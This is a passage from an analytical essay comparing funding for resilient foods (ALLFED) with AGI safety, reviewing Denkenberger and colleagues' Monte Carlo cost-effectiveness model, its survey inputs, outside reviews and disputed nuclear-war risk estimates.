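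For the same reason, one fund's split can't show whether the field is unbalanced. With logarithmic returns, the best overall division is in proportion to importance, so if AI were 100 times as important, it should get 99% of the combined total. But a single fund has to consider what everyone else is giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could rightly have given everything to AI if other donors had ignored AI. Now that they give heavily to it, moving $1 million from AI to food would reduce the AI total by less than 0.1%, and that $1 million would have more than covered ALLFED's 2025 appeal.

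### Resilient foods against AGI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues tried to make this comparison for resilient foods and AGI safety. They gave each uncertain input a range of values, and software drew from those ranges up to 32,000 times to produce a spread of results. They built two versions of the model, one taking its most speculative inputs from a survey of catastrophic-risk researchers and the other from the judgment of a co-author, Anders Sandberg.

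In the survey version, the chance of nuclear war averages 0.6% a year and preparation stays useful for 20 years. A war would destroy 42% of humanity's long-term potential, and about $100 million of research and planning would prevent 30% of that loss. Multiplying the averages gives:

0.006 × 20 × 0.42 × 0.30 ≈ 0.015

The money would save about 1.5% of humanity's long-term potential. Protecting against smaller shocks, which cut the world's food output by around 10%, would save about as much again.

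The model uses an estimate of about 500 AI safety researchers by the time dangerous systems exist, and the assumption that doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Each extra researcher would then avert an average of 0.006% of the risk (3% ÷ 500), at a cost of $6 million over a career. The model raises the 0.006% somewhat, because the first researchers added achieve more than the last and may attract others.

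| Money for resilient foods | Survey version: advantage over AGI safety | Chance that food is better | Sandberg's version: advantage over AGI safety | Chance that food is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 400 times | 98% | 100 times | 99% |
| Average over the whole program | 20 times | 92% | 10 times | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 84% | 4 times | 93% |

The advantage is largest for the next dollar because the world had spent less than $1 million directly on the subject. If returns are logarithmic, a dollar is worth 100 times as much when total spending is $1 million as when it is $100 million.

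*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, a companion paper by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, found a smaller advantage for planning how to survive without industry. It estimated a 50% to 88% chance that spending about $40 million this way would be more cost-effective than spending on AGI safety. It still concluded that AGI safety is more important and should get more money overall.

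Percentages like 98% are less reliable than they sound. Of the 32 researchers who received the survey, eight replied. Four of the eight had ties to ALLFED, and two had co-written the paper. The questions also assumed that nuclear war would reduce humanity's potential and that food research would help. The two versions' average estimates of how much a 10% food shortfall would harm the long-term future are 13% and 0.03%, which differ by a factor of more than 400. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and ask readers to treat the results cautiously.

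They also tested how many inputs had to be pessimistic at once to reverse the result for the next dollar. It took three in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. But "pessimistic" meant the unfavorable end of their own ranges, so the test doesn't show whether the result would hold if those ranges are wrong.

One input to the model accounts for possible harm from the research itself. If leaders knew that people could still be fed during a nuclear winter, they might fear war less or build more weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev named the nuclear winter studies as one reason for reducing the Soviet arsenal. The model subtracts 4% for this harm in the survey version and 0.4% in Sandberg's, which seems low for an effect that nobody has measured.

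The Unjournal, which arranges public reviews of research, asked three outside experts to assess the paper. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, thought it could be extremely important for global priorities, but that moving money away from AI because of this paper alone would be "premature". He wanted evidence that spending $86 million would beat doing nothing, since food prices in a crisis would push companies toward resilient foods anyway. Anca Hanea, an expert on probability, noted that the authors had varied the model's inputs but had not tested its structure. The model treats the two disasters as if neither could affect the other. The authors replied that nuclear risk and AGI would interact in many ways, and the paper leaves those interactions to future research.

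The model's inputs are also dated. It estimates what a dollar would achieve after AGI safety has received $3 billion. That level was far off in 2022, when AGI safety received about $10 million a year by the paper's count, but it now seems close. Once spending passes it, the comparison shifts in food's favor. Two other changes favor AI. The model puts the risk from AI at about 5.4%, while the summit survey's median for all causes is 25%, or 4.6 times as high. And if AGI arrives in 2033, food preparations will be useful for about seven years instead of 20, which cuts their value by a factor of 2.9.

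Together these two changes cut food's advantage by a factor of about 13. In the survey version, the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods would then do half as much good as a dollar spent on AI, and the whole program would be only slightly better than spending on AI. The next dollar for resilient foods would still do about 30 times as much good as a dollar for AI, or six times as much if total spending on resilient foods has since grown to, say, $5 million. This update is rough, and it understates food's advantage because the 25% includes risks other than AI. But it suggests that the case for giving ALLFED a few million dollars is much stronger than the case for giving it $100 million.

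### How dangerous is nuclear war to humanity's future?

Some critics would change the nuclear war inputs by far more than that. One analyst, who studied how countries could prepare for nuclear and volcanic winters, put the chance of a war with at least 100 detonations in the United States, Russia or China at about 0.1% a year. The survey version's figure is six times as high, even though it is for a much larger war. The analyst also expected much milder cooling in most cases, and thought trade and ordinary changes in farming would usually be enough. ALLFED replied that some peer-reviewed work puts the risk of nuclear war as high as 1% a year.

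The disagreement about extinction is far wider. In the discussion below *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a reader estimated the chance that nuclear war will wipe out humanity in a given year at about six in a trillion. Ord's figure for direct extinction works out to about five in a million a year, more than 800,000 times as high. Ord explained that he had treated a collapse of civilization as roughly ten times as likely as direct extinction, with a 90% chance of recovery, so collapse and direct extinction contributed equally to his total estimate.

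Ord's estimates are round working assumptions, and he could easily be off by a factor of ten. The reader's estimate of six in a trillion depends on the calculation having covered every way a nuclear war could kill everyone. Even a one-in-a-million chance that it missed one would matter far more than the estimate itself.

Much of the long-term value of resilient foods in the food model, however, comes from the possibility that civilization would collapse and never fully recover, or would recover with worse values, so the model doesn't depend on direct extinction. Another participant in the discussion thought a second civilization might develop too slowly to get through its own dangerous period, because the first would have used up the easily available resources. Ord expected rebuilding to be easier and faster than building civilization the first time. If he is right, resilient foods matter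 much less for the distant future, and AI looks like the better choice for a longtermist.

Preparing for food shortfalls could still save a great many people alive today. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that saving a life costs $0.20 to $400 through preparing for a 10% food shortfall and $16 to $12,000 through AGI safety. For comparison, they cite the charity evaluator GiveWell's range of $900 to $7,000 for global health programs. Denkenberger's group produced the food and AI estimates itself, and they are probably optimistic. But bad weather on several continents at once could cause a shortfall of that size, so this argument for preparing holds even if a large nuclear war is as unlikely as the critics think.
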